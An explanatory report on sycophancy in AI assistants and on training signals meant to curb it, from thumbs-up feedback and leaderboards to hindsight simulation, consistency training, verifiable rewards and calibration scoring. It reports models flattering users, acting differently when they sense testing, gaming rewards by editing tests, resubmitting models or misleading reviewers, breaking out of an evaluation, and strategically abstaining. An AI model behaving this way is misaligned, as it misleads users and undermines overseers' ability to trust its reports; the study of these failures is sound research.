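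The episode resembles a natural experiment, because many people used the old version, then the new one, then the old one again. It is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic. But it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. To separate the effects of just the three changes it named, OpenAI would have to train and compare eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It gave no figure for how often either version agreed with users who were wrong. The earlier version had also learned partly from thumbs ratings, so the comparison is only between more and less of this feedback.

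Even so, the events match what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users, including the reassuring test results.

### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Developers can also optimise for approval when they choose which version of a model to show the public. Chatbot Arena uses the votes described earlier as preference data to rate and rank models. A high rank brings publicity, so a developer has a reason to submit the version voters like most.

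In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta described this version as optimised for conversation, and it took second place. The downloadable version was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good. If each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

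These are cases of tuning for votes rather than specifically for agreement. Length and formatting also influence Arena voters, and the site has offered rankings adjusted for both since 2024. Nobody has shown how much of Maverick's lead came from agreeing with people.

### How developers test for sycophancy before release

OpenAI reported a sycophancy score in its system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. It graded each model's replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and might draw out a bad reply. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark listing, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the test measured something close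 to what the training had optimised.

Anthropic relies on simulated conversations, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, an AI investigator plays the user, sets the model's instructions and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Another AI then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits. These include sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and encouragement of delusions, which it scores separately. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than the company's earlier models.

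The judge scores every transcript on nearly every trait, including traits that have little to do with the scenario, so Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret. Suppose only 5% of scenarios are likely to elicit flattery, and a model scores 8 out of 10 for flattery on those, which is very bad, and 1 on the rest. Its average would be 1.35, which looks excellent. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same scenarios.

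A model can score lower on sycophancy without being more honest in every respect. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. It would write that the moon landing was faked if the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asked it to. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false but considered it low-harm. Here the model was deferring to the deployer, which the definition of sycophancy above largely leaves out.

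Anthropic measures guessing separately, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience that the model answers from memory. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero, so by the earlier formula, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would have widened the gap between their scores.

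Reducing sycophancy can also have drawbacks. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### Why the companies' scores cannot be compared

Comparing the companies' older announcements would be misleading. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, including Opus 4.5, scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. An online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), traced this claim to the company's own announcements. OpenAI's scores imply a fall of 64% from GPT-4o to the standard GPT-5 model. The two companies started from different models and used different prompts and graders, so Anthropic's larger percentage fall doesn't show that it improved more. A large fall may also just mean that the older model was very sycophantic. When Google announced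 Gemini 3 in November 2025, it promised reduced sycophancy but gave no figure to compare with the other two.

Running the same test on different companies' models avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has done this, and in its data Claude Opus 4.7 scored much better on sycophancy than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). But Anthropic chose the test, and another might have given a different result. SycEval and ELEPHANT, for example, gave different results for Gemini.

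Models may also behave better in a test than in use. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a simulated emotional-support conversation. The model handled a very dependent user well by declining to make major decisions for them and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Internally, the model seemed to be treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nothing in it mentioned grading.

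This seems to be getting more common. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November 2026, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. A good sycophancy score might therefore overstate how well the model treats real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

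### What real conversations show

Measurements of real traffic avoid the problem of artificial tests, but few exist. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported preliminary figures from live use, in which sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. It did not give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy had become rare.

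*The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and reported in November 2025 that replies opened with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as some form of "no". This doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT agrees too readily, because many of those users may have been right, and people don't share a random sample of their conversations.

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. In one pattern they describe, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall, but they were much more common in personal areas such as relationships. The users, who were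 real rather than simulated, gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more potential for harm. Training on thumbs ratings like these would make such replies more common.

None of these studies measures how often assistants agree with people who are wrong. To measure that, a researcher would need to know who was right, but when the conversation is about a quarrel, the transcript usually contains only one person's side.

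### Reported harms and lawsuits

Some families allege that ChatGPT contributed to a death by agreeing with a user. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. The states accuse the company of various illegal activities, and many of their claims resemble the social media claims Meta had recently settled, so sycophancy is at most part of their case. When families were in a San Francisco court in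 November, it was still unsettled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

These remain allegations. Even if a court accepted them, they would be weak evidence of how common such harm is, because lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes. The lawsuits could still provide information that system cards do not, if the courts make internal documents about training and launch decisions public.

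### Commercial reasons to please, and not to

A company that earns money from subscriptions or frequent use benefits when people enjoy its assistant, and in the experiments described earlier, people said they were more likely to return to an agreeable one. OpenAI launched the April update because trial users liked it, which shows how this incentive can lead to flattery that nobody intended. Customers sometimes ask for warmth directly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then made GPT-5 friendlier and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests.

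Developers also face pressure to reduce sycophancy. Users were among those who objected to the April update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Developers now advertise low sycophancy, which suggests that customers want more than agreement. People who rely on an assistant for work lose time and money when it is wrong, and may switch to a competitor.

The balance between the two pressures depends on how often users discover mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pleasing but wrong answer makes a user 2 percentage points more likely to renew a subscription, but discovering the error makes them 20 points less likely to. Such answers then increase renewals overall as long as users discover fewer than one in ten of the errors. A programmer whose code fails will usually find out the same day. But if an assistant persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, that person may never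 find out that the advice was bad. Competition therefore probably does more to correct sycophancy in programming than in personal advice.

OpenAI first responded to the April failure by promising to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when users eventually see the results of the advice they took, but otherwise long-term satisfaction still reflects only their approval.

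## Trials of other reward signals: later feedback, written principles and checkable results

Rewarding long-term satisfaction helps only if users eventually find out how the advice turned out. Some researchers have tried showing raters the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it. Others keep the usual training and correct the habits it produces, or replace the rater with a program that checks the result.

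### Judging advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who also ran the simulated-shop study of misleading claims, designed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). The assistant finishes its conversation and the customer makes a decision. A language model then simulates what happens next, and a rater judges which of two conversations was better only after that simulation. The researchers chose simulation because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice raises practical and ethical problems.

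A rater who judges at the end of a conversation has to predict how things will go, and the assistant's words influence that prediction. Immediate ratings therefore reward the assistant for raising hopes. In RLHS, developers can withhold the conversation from the simulator that produces the outcome, so cheerful claims about a television cannot change whether the simulated television has a feature the customer wants. The claims may still persuade the customer to buy it, but the rater sees the result before judging.

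Some consequences arrive late, and Liang and colleagues calculate how much a limited view of the future can mislead. If the rater sees N steps beyond the conversation, the apparent difference between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where the rewards are per step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The result covers only what the rater has not yet seen, so errors in the simulation come on top.

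The main test used the same kind of simulated shop as the earlier study, in which only the assistant can see the table of product features. The customer wants one feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and chooses one of three products or none. The customer's result is:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a product with it

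A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.67. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the rater and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Customer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
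| After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would score 0. Immediate ratings therefore produced an assistant worse than no assistant at all, while hindsight feedback produced a modestly useful one.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B. At first, people rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the hindsight version. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Regret was much rarer with the hindsight version, at 23% compared with 64%, and the average result was higher, at 0.43 compared with −0.16.

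Participants chose imaginary products and read answers generated in advance, so the study is better evidence about honesty in shopping advice than about advice in general. The benefit carried over unevenly to other tests. Average accuracy on tests for made-up information rose from 44% to 50%, while a measure of how far answers shift with the user's preferences fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

### What a simulator has to know

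A shop is easy to simulate because the feature table shows whether the product is suitable, which may be why the smaller simulator did nearly as well. There is no such table for a quarrel with a friend or an unusual illness. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to mislead the rater, since the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant said. But the assistant can still learn those errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a useless remedy works, the rater will see simulated patients recover and reward the assistant for recommending it.

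Comparing outcomes one at a time can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a rater compares the replies "you are fine" and "have it checked" for the mole with a 5% chance of being dangerous. In 95% of simulations, the mole is harmless and the patient who stayed at home has avoided a visit. A rater who always picks the better outcome therefore prefers "you are fine" 95% of the time. That reply gets a reward almost 3 points higher under the Bradley-Terry model, although it does five times as much harm on average.

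The comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much, even when one error is 100 times as harmful as the other. This problem hardly arises in the shop, where every result lies between −1 and 1. For medical advice, raters would have to see many simulated patients at once or score how bad each outcome was.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

A simpler approach keeps the reward unchanged and adds training examples. In an influential 2023 paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. A model can't do well on these by always agreeing or always disagreeing, so it has to rely on what it has already learned.

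The balance between users who are right and users who are wrong in the examples matters. If every user were wrong and each question had two options, a model could answer perfectly without knowing the subject by choosing the option the user did not favour. It would then contradict users who were right.

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as the examples, so developers don't have to write correct ones. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe the basic procedure, which Chua and colleagues had developed earlier:

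1. The model answers a plain question.
2. The researchers add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

Irpan and colleagues introduced a variant that penalises the squared difference between the internal activity that the altered question produces in the model and the activity that the plain one produced. Neither version needs a separately trained sycophancy detector or access to the reward model, whereas the agreement penalty discussed earlier can need them.

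Irpan and colleagues tested both on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The last column gives an estimate of how often it would have avoided that answer without the suggestion.

| | Before training | Trained on own answers | Trained on own activity | No suggestion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
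| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

The estimate assumes that a model's unprompted errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of plain questions wrong, so it would pick any particular wrong option 13% of the time. An experiment supports this figure. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity from the plain question into the model as it read the altered one, it picked the suggested option 14% of the time.

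By this standard, training on the models' own answers removed about 30% to 45% of the effect of the user's suggestion and changed accuracy on plain questions by less than two points. The source of the examples matters a great deal, since fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

Consistency training reinforces whatever answer the model would have given anyway, even if it is wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe. They also had to decide which parts of a prompt were irrelevant. That is easy for "I like answer A" in an exam question, but much harder when a user describes a dispute and mixes facts and opinion in the same sentence.

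### When the correction goes too far

None of the models in the table seems to have become contrary overall, since a model that had learned to reject any suggestion would score above the last column. But the test contains only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't measure how a model responds when the user is right. If a perfectly consistent model answered 66% of questions correctly on its own, it would stay at 66% even when used by a specialist who is right 90% of the time, because it would ignore the specialist.

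Evidence from other methods suggests that this is a real danger. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad described earlier, making small models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

Irpan and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they used consistency training against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98% to 73% on one test. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests with proper answers would help. The equivalent for sycophancy would be adding examples in which the user is right.

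### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also have an AI judge compare answers against written principles. People can read and revise the principles, and the judge can take in more information than a human rater has time for. Written principles can include distinctions that a thumbs-up can't convey, such as that a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary doctor's visit.

The judge still has to interpret the principles. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such rewards fail, points out that the assistant learns from one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The wording of the principles can also teach agreement by accident, as the experiment with well-meant grading criteria showed.

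In the RLHS experiments, what information the judge had mattered more than whether the judge was a person. Llama 3.1 70B supplied the ratings both for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and for the one trained on later feedback. With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to make false claims, because the judge rated how satisfied the customer felt, without access to the product table. The assistant learned better behaviour when the same judge was shown the outcome before rating.

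### AI agents that search for a correction

Developers usually find corrections by trial and error, which takes researchers a lot of time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to AI agents. The study covered ten failures, one at a time, including sycophancy, deception and "concealing uncertainty", which means answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance.

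For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see one another's results, but could not train the small model on the output of a stronger one. They worked for up to 48 hours to improve a score based on three to five public tests. On each test,

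gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would average 33% but score 0. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly worsened performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

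For each of the ten failures, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually in simulated multi-turn conversations. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so relying on a single sycophancy score is risky for developers.

In runs that compared versions of the set-up, the complete version closed only 23–29% of the gap on sycophancy. Almost all the methods (98%) built on Wei and colleagues' work by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that had to propose more original methods did at least as well on the tests but worse in the simulated conversations. The three checks for damage would not show whether a model had begun to reject users' true claims.

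Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

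In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some of that alignment training, and the score covers only these ten failures.

### Rewards that a program can check

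With a verifiable reward, a program checks whether each answer is right, so training doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference tuning, by contrast, as teaching taste. In GRPO, a common way to train with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the same problem several times. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

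Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Sounding confident or agreeing with the user earns no extra points. This fits Wen and colleagues' control experiments, in which rewarding true answers made models more accurate but raised people's approval only slightly or not at all.

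If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all eight 92% of the time, while one with a 30% chance does so only 6% of the time. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has and does not add new ones. The runs behind that conclusion used at most a few processors, so they can't show whether it holds for the largest models.

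Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training unusually well. Exercises have known answers, programs have tests, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. DeepSeek R1 showed how much such rewards could improve a model's reasoning, and they are probably a large part of why AI has advanced so quickly in these two fields. Repeating the checks also costs little, so a model can practise on far more exercises than human raters could mark.

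### Ways to score well without doing the task

When a program assigns the reward, a model can score well by exploiting whatever the program doesn't check, which is called reward hacking. A coding model can write a program that handles only the cases in the tests, or it can change the tests. Wang and colleagues point out that in reasoning tasks, if only the final answer counts, a lucky guess with invented working gets the same reward as a sound derivation. They conclude that human ratings, AI judges and verifiable rewards share the same flaw, because each replaces a complicated aim with a simpler score. But the size of the flaw varies, since a formal proof checker rejects invented steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

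Adding further rewards can create new ways to score well without being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and good presentation earns up to 1.5, a well-presented wrong answer can outscore a badly presented right one. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book's remedy is to make the other rewards depend on correctness, so that presentation earns points only when the answer is right.

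Chen and colleagues' agents had a checkable target too, and some of them cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it built training data that imitated the tests.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods.

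Some cases fell into more than one group. Only the lucky resubmissions reached the top three, and none became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might catch a smaller share of more determined attempts.

Agents may also try to learn how they are scored. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Training on scores could plausibly encourage this, but behaviour in one evaluation can't show which part of the training caused it.

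### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Training with verifiable rewards can encourage guessing, as tests do when they give no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model guesses in six of eight attempts, gets one guess right, and abstains in the other two. If only a right answer earns a point, the average score is 0.125, and the abstentions fall below it with a score of 0. The guesses average about 0.17, slightly above the overall average, so training makes guessing more common even though five of the six guesses were wrong.

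A penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, reverses this. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesses average −0.67 and the abstentions 0. Only the marks change, so the program that checks the answers can stay the same. OLMo 3's refusals rose during training with verifiable rewards, so such training doesn't inevitably increase guessing.

### Questions that no program can mark

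Most personal advice and much research have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above that.

A reward based on such a judge would carry very little information about which proposals are good. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would only reproduce their opinions, since nobody knows yet how most of the proposals would turn out.

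*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents doing work of this kind could produce convincing research with systematic errors that both they and the people checking it miss, even if no agent intends harm. Developers who relied on that research would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that already had public tests, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

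### Choosing between the signals

Each alternative deals with some of the errors that immediate approval encourages, and has weaknesses of its own.

| | Reduces | Leaves or introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Promises that sound good and turn out badly | The simulator's errors, and rare disasters if raters compare single outcomes |
| Consistency training | Answers that change to suit the user's opinion | Errors the model makes unprompted, and deafness to users who are right |
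| AI judges with written principles | Dependence on raters' unstated tastes | The judge's blind spots, and side effects of the wording |
| Verifiable rewards | Any advantage from sounding right | Gaps in the check, and guessing if abstention earns nothing |

Developers can use several of these signals at once, but then have to decide how much weight to give each one. OpenAI was already rewarding correctness alongside users' approval when it trained the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In the mole example, a program could check the diagnosis against a later biopsy, but developers would still have to penalize a missed cancer more heavily than a needless visit.

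## Trials of training for calibrated probabilities and sound decisions

Several recent methods train models directly to make sound decisions. Some reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, and others teach it to choose the best action given a probability and how bad each outcome would be.

### Why a squared-error penalty rewards honesty

The most obvious penalty for a misstated probability is the distance between the model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This penalty encourages exaggeration. Suppose a model believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30.

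Squaring the distance solves the problem. If the model's true belief is p and it reports q, then

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p, which makes this a proper scoring rule. In the example, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for reporting p and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Glenn Brier proposed this measure, now known as the Brier score, in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The term p(1 − p) is the penalty due to uncertainty, and a model can reduce it only by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

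The squared penalty is mild near 0% and 100%. If a model believes a mole has a 5% chance of being dangerous but reports 0%, its average penalty rises by only 0.05² = 0.0025, even though the false report reverses the decision. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no upper limit on its penalty for ruling out something that then happens, but it is harder to combine with a reward for right answers.

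### Adding honesty to a reward for right answers

A model trained only to avoid the squared penalty could give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence and never lose a point. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtracted the penalty from an ordinary reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right expects p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns nothing.

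They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those from training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Discrimination again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

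| | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, before training | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
| Familiar task, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| Familiar task, with the squared penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other tests, before training | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Six other tests, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Six other tests, with the squared penalty | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

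The squared penalty removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made confidence a better indicator of which answers were right, which Leng and colleagues' corrections to RLHF had not done. A similar experiment in mathematics reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on the familiar task fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the reward still had an error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests, which is large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

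Others have not always reproduced the effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a similar reward. The model's stated confidence stayed at 91–93% throughout the longest run, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't refute the method. However, supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached a calibration error of about 3 points.

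### When a model earns more by giving up

If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher reward than an honest attempt. When the squared penalty counts double, an honest model with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero, so it does better on these hard questions. With the logarithmic score at its ordinary weight, this happens whenever p is below about 65%.

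*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn to exploit this. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with different rewards on questions like those Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
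| Right answers, with the squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the penalty did proportionally more damage on harder questions. The results were less consistent in mathematics, where the doubled penalty did no harm on one collection of problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level on a harder one. The formula shows that there is an incentive to give up, but it can't predict whether a model will learn to do so during training.

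Models that gave up wrote replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Abstaining this way is reasonable for a user who wants no answer below 50% confidence, but the 50% threshold came from a weight in a formula, not from the user.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A user could set the threshold, for example by asking the model to answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme provides a reward for training a model to do this, but an earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed, because the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the user set.

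*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to a detail of GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt's score with its group's average. The usual version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a group has four right answers and four wrong ones. With a 50% threshold, right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a 90% threshold, right answers still score 1 but wrong ones score −9, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. After the division, right answers get +1 and wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the heavier penalty disappears.

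He and colleagues left out the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. As the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. On a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level.

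They also prove a neat connection with Damani and colleagues' reward. At a threshold t, let a right answer score 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q. Adding up its scores over all thresholds gives

right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

wrong answer: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are the rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The squared penalty thus trains a model for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Thresholds above 95% cover only a twentieth of that range, so the penalty for a false "you are fine" is mild.

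Tan and colleagues show that a developer can weight some thresholds more heavily and still reward honesty. A developer could therefore train a medical assistant with a scoring rule that gives high thresholds more weight. Even a seemingly neutral rule contains an assumption about which errors matter.

### Rewarding text by what a reader can predict from it

A paragraph of advice contains many claims, and a single confidence figure can't describe them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead scored the reader's predictions. After reading the model's paragraph, a reader assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

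Suppose a clinical note gives condition A a probability of 60% and condition B 30%, and the patient has B. A reader who relies on the note gives B a probability of 30%, and the reward is −1.2. If the note had stated A as certain, the reader might have given B only 1%, for a reward of −4.6. The reward in either case does not depend on how much the reader liked the note.

Training uses predictions as a proxy for decisions because tracing every choice a user makes to its results would be very difficult. A reader with calibrated predictions can correctly estimate the average loss from each course of action and choose the one with the smallest. The reader judges how bad each outcome would be, so the model doesn't need that information.

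Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged them into a summary with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to express doubt, and reinforcement learning then improved its score, which was based on a reader's predictions. Another model served as the reader during training because human predictions would have been too expensive.

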